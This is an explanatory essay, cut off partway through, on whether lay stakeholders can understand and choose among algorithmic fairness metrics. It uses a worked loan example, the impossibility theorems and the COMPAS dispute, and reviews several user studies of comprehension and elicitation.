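# Can lay people engage with the mathematics of fairness metrics, or should their preferences be elicited in simpler ways?

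## What are lay people being asked to judge?

A fairness metric is a formula that measures how differently a decision model treats groups of people, or similar individuals. The model might predict who will repay a loan, which job seeker suits a vacancy or which defendant will be arrested again, and a bank, an employer or a court then acts on the prediction. Computer scientists have proposed 109 of these metrics, with more than 20 in wide use, according to *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026). The same model is often fair by one metric and unfair by another, so whoever checks it for bias has to choose among metrics, and the choice is partly a value judgement.

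In most organisations, data scientists choose which fairness metric to use. Researchers are increasingly trying to involve lay stakeholders in that choice. These are people who are affected by a model's decisions or work with them, but who have no training in building such models. Researchers broadly agree that these people should have a say, but disagree about whether to show them the formulas.

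### Whom, how and how much

Luo and colleagues break a fairness assessment into three decisions: whom to protect, how to protect them, and to what extent.

Choosing whom to protect means choosing features, which are the items of information a model holds about a person. Experts tend to start from the features that anti-discrimination law covers, such as age, gender and race. The German Credit Dataset, 1,000 loan records used in much fairness research, has 20 features per applicant, but experts who use it often check only age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. Mathematically, any feature can split applicants into groups, including whether they gave the bank a telephone number. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the chapter *Classification* of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, warn that this choice has "profound consequences", because it determines which groups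 an investigation will highlight. They also explain that a bank can't avoid the problem by deleting the sensitive feature, because other features correlate with it. Visiting Pinterest, for instance, correlated slightly with being female, and a model with enough such features can in effect reconstruct the deleted one.

Deciding how to protect people means choosing a metric, and this choice involves most of the mathematics. The last decision is the fairness threshold, which is the largest departure from a metric's ideal value that a person will accept. Real models almost never score perfectly, so people need a threshold to decide whether a model's score is acceptable.

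### One loan model and its scores

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans for applicants from two groups of 100 people each. Suppose also that everyone knows which applicants would repay, though this never happens in practice.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 48 | 24 |
| Would repay, refused | 12 | 6 |
| Would not repay, approved | 8 | 14 |
| Would not repay, refused | 32 | 56 |
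| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who truly have the outcome in question. Here the outcome is repayment, and the base rates are 60% in Group A and 30% in Group B.

The main group metrics each compare a fraction between the two columns of this table. They differ in which people they count in the numerator and denominator. In the formulas below, Ŷ = 1 means that the model approves the applicant, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, and the vertical bar means "given". Each metric requires the stated probability to be the same in both groups.

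- Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, concerns everyone who applies: P(Ŷ = 1). The model approves 56 of 100 people in Group A and 38 of 100 in Group B, so the rates are 56% and 38%, and the metric fails.
- Equal opportunity concerns only the people who would repay: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1). The rates are 48/60 and 24/30, which is 80% in both groups. Statisticians call this fraction the true positive rate, or TPR.
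- Predictive equality concerns only the people who would not repay: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0). The rates are 8/40 and 14/70, or 20% in both groups. This is the false positive rate, or FPR.
- Equalized odds requires equal opportunity and predictive equality together. The model satisfies it exactly.
- Predictive parity concerns only the people whom the model approves: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1). Of the 56 approved in Group A, 48 would repay, or 86%. Of the 38 approved in Group B, 24 would, or 63%. The name for this fraction is precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), and on this metric the model fails.

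So one expert could truthfully report that the model is perfectly fair on equalized odds, and another that it is unfair by 18 percentage points on demographic parity or about 23 on predictive parity.

There is a case for each metric. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a guide that accompanies an open-source toolkit for checking models, recommends demographic parity where the data are known to contain biases, because it ignores the recorded outcomes. Equalized odds and equal opportunity depend on those outcomes being a good measure of what the bank cares about. That is a weakness in lending, where a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Demographic parity has a different weakness, which is that the bank could satisfy it by keeping its careful model for Group A and choosing 56 people from Group B by lottery. Only about 17 of those 56 would repay, and Group B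 would then acquire a bad record through no fault of its own.

A variant, conditional statistical parity, compares approval rates only among people who share some legitimate characteristic, such as the same level of savings. Adding this condition can change the conclusion. Fairlearn gives the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where men had the higher admission rate overall because women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to enter. When each department was examined separately, only four of 85 showed a bias against women, and six showed a bias against men.

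Some metrics compare individuals instead of groups. The attribute-flip test changes one feature of an application, such as gender, keeps everything else fixed and runs the model again. The score is the share of applicants whose decision stays the same. Several studies with lay participants call this test counterfactual fairness, but that term comes from a causal definition in which changing a person's gender also changes anything else in their record that gender had influenced. Consistency measures whether people with similar features receive the same decision. The version that Luo and colleagues use calculates the gap between each applicant's decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) and the average decision of their five nearest neighbours in the data. For example, an approved applicant with four approved neighbours has a gap of 0.2. The score is 1 minus the average gap across all applicants.

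The totals in the loan table don't determine either of these scores. If the bank's model never receives group membership as an input, it automatically passes the flip test for group membership, but the approval rates can still be 56% and 38%. A person who cares about the flip test and a person who cares about demographic parity would then reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either being mistaken.

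The names of the metrics can themselves cause confusion. Some studies, including those of Luo and colleagues, call predictive parity the outcome test. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) uses "predictive parity" for a family of metrics about error rates, which is almost the opposite usage. The word "positive" also has different moral connotations in different settings. A false positive in lending is a person who gets a loan and would not repay it, while in criminal justice it is a person whom the court's software labels dangerous and who would have stayed out of trouble.

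### What the threshold adds

Experts mostly use two conventions. One accepts a gap of up to 10 percentage points between groups, and the other accepts any approval ratio of at least 80%. The loan model fails both on demographic parity, with a gap of 18 points and a ratio of 38/56, or 68%. The conventions can disagree. A lender that approves 5% of one group and 3% of another has a gap of 2 points and a ratio of 60%, so it passes the first and fails the second.

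The widely used 80% threshold comes from United States employment law, where falling below it is initial evidence of discrimination, not proof. Fairlearn maintains that the rule has no validity outside that setting, and that using it elsewhere confuses what is fair with what is legal. If that's right, experts have no correct threshold to offer, and a loan applicant's view on how much inequality to tolerate carries as much weight as a data scientist's. The applicant still has to know what the percentage measures, because with a tolerance of 20 percentage points, the loan model passes on demographic parity but fails on predictive parity.

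### Why no model can satisfy everyone

It would be convenient if the bank could repair its model until every metric came out equal. In general it can't, and the reason is arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this with a single equation:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Here p is the group's base rate, and the other symbols are the fractions defined above. (Chouldechova writes the last term as one minus the false negative rate, which equals the TPR.) Approved payers make up a share p × TPR of the group and approved non-payers a share (1−p) × FPR, so the ratio of non-payers to payers among approved applicants is (1−p) × FPR divided by p × TPR. By the definition of precision, that ratio is also (1−PPV)/PPV. Setting the two equal and solving for FPR gives the equation.

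This holds for both groups, where the three terms multiply to 0.20. In Group A, p/(1−p) is 60/40, or 1.5; (1−PPV)/PPV is 8/48, or about 0.167; and TPR is 0.8. In Group B, the same terms are 30/70, or about 0.429; 14/24, or about 0.583; and 0.8.

Suppose the bank wants the same PPV, TPR and FPR in both groups. The left-hand side and the last two terms on the right would then be identical for A and B, but the first term on the right would still differ, because it depends only on the base rate. The equation can't hold for both groups, so the bank can't equalize all three metrics.

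The bank chooses what to give up. The table below keeps Group A as it was and shows three ways of treating Group B. In the second, the bank finds a way to refuse ten of the 14 people it had approved who would not repay. In the third, it raises approvals to 56. On the most favourable assumption, these include all 30 people who would repay, and the other 26 would not.

| | Group A | B, original | B, stricter | B, 56 approvals |
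|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 56% | 38% | 28% | 56% |
| TPR | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% | 6% | 37% |
| PPV | 86% | 63% | 86% | 54% |

The stricter version achieves predictive parity and keeps equal opportunity, but a non-payer in Group A is now about three and a half times as likely to get a loan as a non-payer in Group B, and Group B's approval rate falls to half of Group A's. The last version achieves demographic parity but meets none of the other criteria.

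Chouldechova's equation doesn't cover the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds, which is the subject of *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026). A group's approval rate equals p × TPR + (1−p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their approval rates differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). For the loan model, that is 0.30 × 0.60, or 18 percentage points. The approval rates are equal only if the base rates match or if the model approves payers and non-payers at the same rate, which would make it useless for telling them apart.

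Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for models that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. One of their conditions, calibration within groups, requires that about 70% of the people in a group who are given a 70% chance of the outcome actually have it. The other two require that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group, and that people who don't have it do too. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. Even for the conditions to nearly hold, the base rates must be nearly equal or prediction nearly perfect. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to a human loan officer as well as a computer.

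Chouldechova's equation shows one more way for yes-or-no decisions to equalise PPV, FPR and TPR when base rates differ. If the model never approves anyone who would fail to repay, PPV is 100% and FPR is zero in both groups, and the bank can still equalise the TPR. Few lenders have such a model. Even a perfect model would not achieve demographic parity, because it would approve 60% of Group A and 30% of Group B. In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie work out the largest sets of common metrics that a model can satisfy at the same time.

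These theorems came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as high-risk at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the program, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Both claims were true. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, covering 6,150 defendants, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so any version of the program that satisfied predictive parity had to have different false positive or false negative rates for the two groups.

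Some scholars argue that statistical metrics don't capture what fairness is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* quotes Ben Green and Lily Hu's objection that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Chouldechova also describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. That seems correct, and it strengthens the case for asking people outside the field, because the mathematics can show which combinations of metrics are impossible but not which metric a bank or a court ought to give up.

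### The dispute over how to ask

Researchers can ask lay people about fairness metrics in two broad ways. In direct explanation, they show people the metrics themselves, and sometimes the model's workings, and ask them to judge or choose. In simplified elicitation, they ask easier questions, such as which of two outcomes is fairer, and infer people's preferred metric from the answers. For example, they might show people the decisions of two models and ask which model discriminates more, or have them divide a sum of money between loan applicants.

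Fairness metrics can be explained directly without algebra. Saha and colleagues presented predictive equality to members of the public as a hiring rule under which the fraction of unqualified men who receive job offers should equal the fraction of unqualified women who do. This wording keeps all of the formula's logic, including the awkward restriction to unqualified people.

Luo and colleagues argue that lay stakeholders should take all three decisions directly, "on equal footing with AI experts". They say that most earlier studies tried to simplify a hard task by keeping the logic of the metrics, the mechanism of the model and its parameters (the numerical weights it puts on each feature) away from people without technical training. As a result, they argue, people cannot take part in the assessment directly, and bias may enter when someone else mediates their preferences. *EARN Fairness*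 (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much the same team, concedes that indirect questions take less mental effort but objects that they mask the metrics, so people's choices may not match their real views.

The loan example shows how that could happen. If a researcher shows someone the original model and the stricter version, and the person calls the original fairer, the researcher might infer a preference for predictive equality, since that is the metric the stricter version violates. But the person may have noticed only that Group B gets 38 loans under one model and 28 under the other, and may care about approval rates. Further questions could separate these explanations, though whether they do so in practice has to be tested. The 2026 study showed the metrics to all its participants and had no comparison group that answered only simpler questions, so its claim about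 mediation is plausible but untested.

The opposing worry is that people can't give a meaningful opinion on a formula they have misread. Saha and colleagues raised it early on, noting that nobody knew whether non-experts understood the definitions well enough "to provide opinions and critiques". *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that the tools researchers have built for lay stakeholders assume users understand the metrics, and that if they don't, "the value of their input is undermined". Verheyden and colleagues favour involving lay people. They built such a tool themselves, and one of them, Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow, is also an author of both papers by Luo and colleagues.

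Fairness metrics are easy to misread, even for professionals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines the false positive rate as the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait, out of everyone predicted to have it. The correct denominator is everyone who lacks the trait. A reader who applied the entry's definition to the loan model would get 14% for Group A and 37% for Group B, instead of the correct 20% for both, and would conclude that the model badly violates equalized odds.

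## Do people understand the metrics once they are explained?

People can understand a fairness metric in at least three ways: they can apply it, predict its effects or explain it. Demographic parity in hiring, for example, requires that men and women receive job offers at the same rate. Someone who can apply the rule can work out that if 10 of 100 male applicants get offers, 20 of 200 female applicants should too. Someone who can predict its effects will see that a company that makes offers to women must also make offers to some men, even if all the men are unqualified. Someone who can explain the rule can put it into their own words without looking at it.

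Different roles require different abilities. Someone checking whether a bank has kept to an agreed metric mostly needs to apply it, while someone choosing between metrics needs to predict their effects, because those effects are what they are choosing between. Being able to explain a metric matters most in a group, where people have to persuade each other.

Two research teams, one in 2020 and one in 2026, briefly explained the metrics to lay people and gave them scored tests of these abilities. Participants did fairly badly in both studies, but both tests have problems, some of them large enough to change what the scores mean.

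### Two surveys about fairness rules

Saha and colleagues ran the earlier tests as online surveys in the United States. Study 1, in August 2019, had 147 participants and covered only demographic parity. Participants read the rule and two worked examples, then answered nine questions with the rule still on the screen. Some questions required them to apply the rule, for instance by judging whether a pictured set of offers obeyed it. Others were about its effects, such as whether it always lets a manager hire only the most qualified people (it does not). Participants then had to explain the rule without seeing it.

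The average comprehension score was 6.2 out of 9. Each participant saw the rule applied to either hiring, employee awards, or a teacher handing out lollipops for art projects. The setting made no detectable difference to comprehension, although people thought a fair decision deserved about 15 hours of effort in hiring and about three hours for the lollipops.

Study 2, in early 2020, had 349 participants and covered four rules, all about hiring: demographic parity, predictive equality, equalized odds and a version of equal opportunity. Each participant saw one rule, now with pictures of the applicants. After the researchers removed some questions that worked badly, the average score was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.

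Participants with at least a bachelor's degree scored 0.14 higher than those who hadn't finished high school, after adjusting for which rule they saw. A high school diploma alone made no difference. Saha and colleagues find this troubling because they expect automated decisions to do the most harm to people with the least education, who would then be the least equipped to object. It seems right to weigh that concern against the spread of scores, though. The standard deviation was 0.22, so many people without degrees outscored many who had them. Self-declared expertise in machine learning had no relationship with the score, but only 15 participants in Study 2 called themselves experts.

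Equal opportunity was the hardest rule for participants, with scores 0.11 below those for demographic parity. The wording used required the fraction of qualified men who do *not* receive offers to equal the fraction of qualified women who do not. Saha and colleagues could have stated the same requirement in terms of people who get offers, since a company that turns down 20% of the qualified people in each group makes offers to the other 80%. Several participants wrote that they didn't understand why a company would turn down qualified candidates at all. The low scores may therefore reflect the negative wording more than equal opportunity itself, but the researchers didn't test the positive wording, so the size of this effect is unknown.

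Saha and colleagues also found that people who understood a rule better were slightly more likely to dislike it. In Study 1, participants who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 out of 9, and those who agreed with it averaged 5.5. One possible reason is that people who grasp a rule can see what it sacrifices. They also raise the more worrying possibility that the people who understand least will be the least likely to protest. But in Study 2 the correlation between comprehension and liking the rule was only −0.11, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in people's rankings. That is too weak to show whether a particular objector or supporter had understood the rule.

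### How much of the score is guessing?

A score of 0.53 shows less understanding than half marks normally would, because most of the questions had only two possible answers. In Study 1, two questions had four options and seven had two, so a person who guessed every time would average 4 out of 9 (2 × 0.25 + 7 × 0.5). The actual average of 6.2 is 44% of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

Study 2 is harder to interpret because people who did well on one question didn't reliably do well on the others. Researchers often measure this consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when consistency is high and should usually be at least about 0.7. Alpha was 0.71 in Study 1 but only 0.38 in Study 2 with all nine questions and all four rules. For each rule, Saha and colleagues then dropped questions until every remaining one correlated reasonably well with the total. This left a different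 test for each rule, and the guessing scores below depend on which questions remained.

| Rule in Study 2 | Four-option questions kept | Two-option questions kept | Expected score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 2 | 5 | 0.43 |
| Equal opportunity, worded negatively | 2 | 2 | 0.38 |
| Predictive equality | 2 | 5 | 0.43 |
| Equalized odds | 2 | 6 | 0.44 |

Guessing would score about 0.42 on average, so 0.53 is only about a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

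The table also weakens the finding about the hardest rule. A guesser would score about 0.05 lower on the equal opportunity test than on the demographic parity test, because a larger share of its questions had four options. Up to half of the 0.11 gap could come from this difference in format. The equal opportunity test had also lost all three of its picture questions, so the two groups weren't taking comparable tests.

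At least one question had a mistake in it. In the versions for demographic parity and equal opportunity, an answer option described "qualified" women as having low net sales, which was the survey's definition of *unqualified*. Participants who noticed the contradiction could have lost a mark because of it.

Guessing is only a rough benchmark, because a person with a firm misconception can do worse than a guesser. An average near the guessing score might therefore include both people who understand the rule well and people who consistently misread it. Some participants in Study 2 do seem to have understood. Those who explained their rule correctly from memory averaged 0.83, while the groups who gave partly correct, vague, wrong or missing explanations averaged between 0.44 and 0.58. Low effort probably lowered the scores too. Participants were paid members of an online panel who spent about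 16 minutes on the survey, and someone with a real stake in the decision might read more carefully.

Many people didn't use the rule they were given, which is perhaps the most important result for direct explanation. The instructions told participants to apply only the stated rule and save their opinions for later. In Study 2, only 174 of the 348 people who answered a question about this said they had done so. Another 148 said they had mixed the rule with their own ideas of fairness, and 26 said they had used only their own ideas. Those who mixed the two scored 0.47 on average, against 0.58 for those who kept to the rule. People who departed from the rule don't seem to have rejected it deliberately, since they were worse at explaining it and disliked it slightly less than those who kept to it.

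When researchers show people a metric and ask whether it is fair, a participant who endorses equalized odds may be endorsing their own idea of equal treatment, which they have read into the definition. The same could happen with a simpler question, but the researcher at least wouldn't assume that the participant had a particular formula in mind.

### The FairAware dashboard

Verheyden and colleagues tested people on a working tool instead of a written rule. The tool, FairAware, is a dashboard for checking an algorithm that suggests job vacancies to job seekers. The team designed it with human resources (HR) professionals, then recruited 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers online to try it. The data came from 10,000 invented candidates, with disadvantages built in for women, older people and other groups, so the researchers knew which biases it contained.

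The dashboard displays four metrics under friendlier names. "Group balance" is demographic parity, measured as the gap between a group's rate of suggestions and the average rate. "Impact ratio" is a group's rate divided by the rate of the most favoured group, like the 38/56 calculation in the loan example. The other two are consistency and the attribute-flip test, which the dashboard calls "what-if fairness". FairAware rescales all four and combines them into an overall fairness score, using weights the user can change.

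Participants went through a tutorial of about nine minutes, took a test, used the dashboard for about 17 minutes and took the same test again. The median score was 39.6% on the first test and 43.2% on the second. Both scores are from people who had already had the metrics explained to them in the tutorial.

The improvement was statistically significant but small, at less than half a mark out of 12.5. It came mainly from the job seekers, and the HR employees showed no significant gain. No comparison group took the test twice without using the dashboard in between, so some or all of the gain could come from seeing the questions a second time.

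These scores partly reflect how well people understood FairAware's overall score, so they don't show that people understood about 40% of what they needed to know about fairness metrics. About 72% of the marks involve the overall score. For example, participants had to explain what a score of 78% means or predict what happens to it when group balance gets worse. Only 16% of the marks explicitly concern the definitions of metrics. Some of the other questions do require a grasp of the metrics, but a person could understand demographic parity well and still lose most of the marks by misunderstanding how FairAware combines its numbers. People did find the combined score confusing. In interviews during the design work, one person took a score of 77% to mean that 77 out of 100 people get fair treatment.

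The questions about the impact ratio are more informative. An impact ratio of 0.75 means that the disadvantaged group gets suggestions at 75% of the privileged group's rate. Before using the dashboard, 40 of the 70 participants chose this answer in a multiple-choice question. Participants then had to explain the metric in their own words, with the multiple-choice question still visible. Of the 40 who had answered correctly, 16 scored zero and only 18 got full marks. Explanations were no better after participants had used the dashboard.

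Verheyden and colleagues conclude, surely correctly, that recognising an answer is easier than producing one. But of the 30 people who got the multiple-choice question wrong or answered "I don't know", 11 (37%) received full marks for their explanation, compared with 45% of those who had chosen correctly. If both questions measured understanding of the impact ratio well, the difference should be much bigger. The marking scheme may partly explain the small difference, because it gave full marks for saying that the metric concerns groups and compares each with the most privileged one, which a participant could write without knowing what 0.75 means. A researcher who had used only one of these questions would therefore have classified many people differently depending on which one they used.

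### Spotting a bad score is easier than weighing metrics

Participants did better when they had to find a bias. They chose a feature, such as age or gender, and named the group that fared worst on it. Of the 70, 42 were right, 14 were unclear, and 14 were wrong. Most of the unclear answers named the feature ("gender") instead of the group ("female"). Only four of the wrong answers named the wrong group, and most of the other ten were too vague to count.

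Neither participants' test scores nor their confidence predicted who would succeed. Participants who spent more time on the task were more likely to succeed, and successful participants were also somewhat younger. But more conscientious people may simply take more time, and the study didn't assign anyone to a longer session, so it doesn't show that a bank or an employer could fix the problem by making people spend longer on the dashboard.

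Understanding the metrics matters little here because the dashboard shows the lowest-scoring groups on its main page and colours the results green, orange or red. Users can find the worst-scoring group without knowing how the scores are calculated. A job seeker who can't define demographic parity can still notice that older candidates get fewer suggestions, which is worth investigating.

Weighing metrics against each other is a different task. If a similar dashboard showed the original loan model, anyone could see that Group B has the lower approval rate. Suppose predictive parity also looks bad, and the bank offers to fix it. To judge that offer, a person has to know that the bank can do it by switching to the stricter model, which approves even fewer people in Group B. Someone who noticed the original gap might well support the fix because it turns a red number green, and then be dismayed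 by the result.

FairAware's users had to set weights for the four metrics to match their own idea of a fair policy. There is no correct set of weights, so Verheyden and colleagues couldn't score this task as they had the first. They suspect that weighing metrics depends more on real understanding than spotting a bias does, but they leave that for future work. One participant called the page for adjusting weights the least helpful, explaining, "I had too little experience."

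### Confidence is a poor guide

Asking people whether they have understood a metric is not a reliable way to find out. In Saha and colleagues' Study 1, more confident participants tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.39, but in Study 2 there was no relationship between confidence and scores. The median participant in both studies agreed that they were confident about applying the rule, even though the average score in Study 2 was not far above guessing.

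Verheyden and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between how well people thought they understood the FairAware dashboard and how well they did on the test. Confidence correlated much more strongly with prior familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51) and with graphs (0.44), and it was lower among people who found the tasks demanding. People's opinions of individual parts of the dashboard also didn't reliably match how well they used them. Seven people named the page with a cause-and-effect diagram as the most helpful, but only two of them used it for its intended task, and two others couldn't interpret the diagram in the test. Five people who complained that the diagram was hard to read interpreted it correctly.

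Verheyden and colleagues' further claim, that familiarity improved confidence but not understanding, is too strong for a study of 70 people. The correlation between familiarity with fairness metrics and test scores was 0.20, and with this sample size the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.4. The confidence questions were also about using the system, such as whether people knew what it would do next time, rather than the metrics specifically. The safer conclusion is that being comfortable with charts and statistics makes people feel that they understand, but that this feeling is only weak evidence that they do.

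Professional experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. The HR employees did no better than the job seekers on the test, and they weren't better judges of their own understanding. Even among the 26 AI practitioners interviewed for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), a minority confused fairness with accuracy or were vague about the metrics. Verheyden and colleagues also make a mistake when they give an example of a misconception that could lead a group astray. Their example is the belief that a high impact ratio means an algorithm is fair, when "it actually indicates the opposite". But by their own definition, a ratio near 1 means that the groups receive suggestions at nearly equal rates, and low ratios indicate discrimination. The mistake doesn't affect their results, but it's a reason not to assume that experts would get full marks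 on tests that lay people fail.

### What more teaching might achieve

Other recent studies touch on comprehension without measuring it in this way. *Understanding Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) assessed the public's understanding by asking survey participants to choose among four metrics in healthcare scenarios. But this choice has no correct answer, and a person can pick equalized odds for a good reason, for a bad one or at random. In *It's the most fair thing to do*, Sarkar and Liem (2024) asked 17 hiring professionals to rate their own understanding and think aloud, which reveals a good deal about their reasoning but doesn't yield a score.

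In *Utility on the brain* (Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald, 2026), 109 participants in Zurich answered questions about false positives and false negatives, chose a metric, and then had to calculate its value correctly for two groups of job seekers before they could continue. This requirement was a sensible precaution, and it shows that people can do the arithmetic when they have the table in front of them and can try again. But everyone in the study had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and a person can calculate a ratio correctly without seeing what would follow from equalising it.

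*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) suggests that explanations can be useful even when nobody has checked whether people understand them. In the study, 48 non-experts made parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a visual display of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. With the display, their decisions were less biased by sex and ethnicity than when they decided alone, but only marginally fairer than with just the recommendations. The researchers generated the bias figures at random, so participants could respond to the display by becoming more careful in general, without working out what the figures measured.

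None of this shows what lay people could learn with proper teaching. Saha and colleagues' participants spent about 15 minutes on one rule, including answering the questions. FairAware's users had less than half an hour with four metrics and a combined score, and they rated the mental effort at 6.2 out of 7. Neither team describes going over wrong answers with participants, which is a large part of how people normally learn mathematics. Neither tested anyone again days or weeks later.

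Verheyden and colleagues argue that if a first session of about 15 minutes produced a measurable gain, understanding should keep improving with use. They may be right, but a gain of half a mark without a comparison group is weak evidence, especially when people's explanations of the impact ratio hadn't improved. The evidence doesn't justify concluding that the metrics are too hard for most people either. The restriction to "people who would repay" or "people whom the bank approves" is awkward, but it isn't advanced mathematics, and a few hours with worked examples and corrections might be enough. A fair test would teach one group that way, give another group only the short explanation, and then check whether people in each group could predict what a bank would have to do to satisfy each metric.

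## What do people choose when they see the metrics?

A person who does badly on a test about equalized odds may still have good reasons for wanting something like it. The case for explaining metrics directly to lay people rests mainly on small studies. Researchers spent an hour or more with each participant, took them through the metrics on a screen, and asked them to choose and explain why. Participants gave detailed answers that often differed from expert practice, but the researchers may sometimes have misinterpreted those answers.

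### Screening calls about child abuse

*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 12 people about a model that predicts which children are at high risk of abuse. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used such a model since 2016 to help staff decide which calls to its child abuse hotline to investigate. Eight participants were social work students, most of whom had already worked with families, and four were parents. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't interview parents who had dealt with the county's child welfare system, so some of the people with the most at stake were missing.

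Each interview took about 90 minutes over video. Participants used a three-screen interface with invented cases modelled on the county's data. One screen showed two cases side by side, and participants said whether the model should treat them alike or give one priority. Another ranked every case by its similarity to a chosen case, using weights the participant set for each feature. The last showed bar charts of the model's performance for any groups the participant picked. Participants thought aloud throughout, and the interviewers asked follow-up questions.

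The interviewers also used diagrams to explain three rules: leaving a sensitive feature out of the model, demographic parity and equalized odds. Participants said whether a fair model should follow each rule for each of five features, such as the child's age and the family's race. They supported equalized odds in 66.7% of their answers, demographic parity in 43.3% and leaving the feature out in 41.7%. These percentages come from only 12 participants, and the 66.7% represents eight people who supported equalized odds for every feature.

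The reasons people gave are more informative. Several participants worked out for themselves that demographic parity is a poor fit when groups have different base rates. One pointed out that children under five aren't yet at school, so fewer adults see them and fewer may report concerns, but this doesn't mean that fewer of them suffer abuse. A data scientist could easily miss this point about how the data was produced.

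The interviews also showed that a "yes" or "no" could mean different things. Two of the students said that nobody should lower the model's accuracy for one group to match its accuracy for another, but one supported equalized odds and the other rejected it. Cheng and colleagues found that participants had in effect answered three different questions: whether following a rule is enough to make a model fair, whether a fair model has to follow it, and whether someone should force the model to follow it.

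The wording of the equalized odds question probably added to the confusion. It asked whether the model should be "equally accurate" at identifying low- and high-risk cases, and many supporters said they wanted accuracy to be high and even across groups. But equal overall accuracy isn't the same as equalized odds. Suppose two groups each contain 50 children at high risk and 50 at low risk. If the model's only errors were missing ten high-risk children in one group and wrongly flagging ten low-risk children in the other, it would be 90% accurate for both groups but badly violate equalized odds. A survey that only counted answers would have hidden these problems, which is a reason to let people talk through their answers and to treat the percentages with caution.

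### Negotiating over a credit model

In *EARN Fairness* (short for explain, ask, review and negotiate), Luo and colleagues gave people a longer list of metrics and then asked them to agree on a choice. The 18 participants, all but one of whom had a university degree, took the role of credit applicants. The researchers trained a model on the German Credit Dataset to accept or refuse applicants, and showed participants its decisions on 200 of them.

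Participants could choose from eight metrics: demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality, equalized odds, predictive parity, conditional statistical parity, the attribute-flip test and consistency. They could apply the first six, which are group metrics, to age, gender or foreign worker status, or to combinations such as young women. The software drew each applicant as an icon and replaced the terms of each formula with coloured blocks of icons. Participants could also change one of the model's decisions and see the effect on the scores.

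After an individual session of about an hour, each participant ranked their top three metrics. Seven put conditional statistical parity first, six the flip test and five consistency, including two people who tied the flip test with consistency. Equal opportunity and equalized odds got one first place each. Nobody put demographic parity first, and five people objected that it ignores whether applicants are qualified. Supporters of conditional statistical parity often wanted to compare similar people, for instance managers with other managers.

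The researchers then formed three teams, mixing people who disagreed, and asked each for a unanimous decision. All three reached one without help. The first team eliminated metrics by majority vote until only conditional statistical parity and the flip test were left, then split three against three. One man argued that under a group metric the bank might refuse him and lend to a woman with the same income. Another member replied that only a selfish person would look at individual fairness alone. The team settled on conditional statistical parity as the general check, with the flip test for customers who complained.

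In the second team, everyone kept their original preference after hearing the others, and a vote failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. The team broke the deadlock by adopting conditional statistical parity together with both individual metrics. In the third team, two people did most of the arguing, and the group eventually put the flip test first, followed by conditional statistical parity.

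So lay people can negotiate about metrics, but all three teams agreed by combining metrics and didn't settle the hardest question, which is what to do when metrics conflict. Suppose women with moderate savings have shorter job histories than men with moderate savings, and the model uses job history but not gender. It passes the flip test for gender but approves a smaller share of these women than of these men, so it fails conditional statistical parity. The bank could equalise the approval rates by setting a lower bar for women, but the model would then fail the flip test. It could instead ignore job history, but the model's predictions would be worse. Ranking the two metrics helps a little, but a team doesn't really know what it has agreed to until it sees how much of one metric it must give up for the other.

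Eight participants found the process mentally demanding, and one called comparing the metrics "mind-twisting". Another could follow the calculations but didn't know "what the point is", and six wanted to hear more about the metrics' practical implications. These last two responses reflect the difference between applying a metric and predicting its effects. Ease of explanation also influenced the choice of metric. A member of the first team argued against consistency partly because they would have to explain to others what a "neighbour" was.

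### A longer study of credit decisions

The most detailed evidence comes from the 2026 study by Luo and colleagues, which used the same dataset. They saw 30 people without AI training in person, for about 110 minutes each. Four participants judged fairness by which features the model should use. The software couldn't handle that approach, so the researchers excluded those four from the analysis, and the results below are for the other 26.

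Participants first spent about 20 minutes choosing and ranking the features on which the model shouldn't discriminate. They then spent about 55 minutes assigning a metric and a fairness threshold to these features. For each metric, they could read a plain description of it and its strengths and limitations, look at a bar chart and the calculation, and inspect the individual applicants. They could also describe a metric of their own to the researcher. Finally, they could change their ranking.

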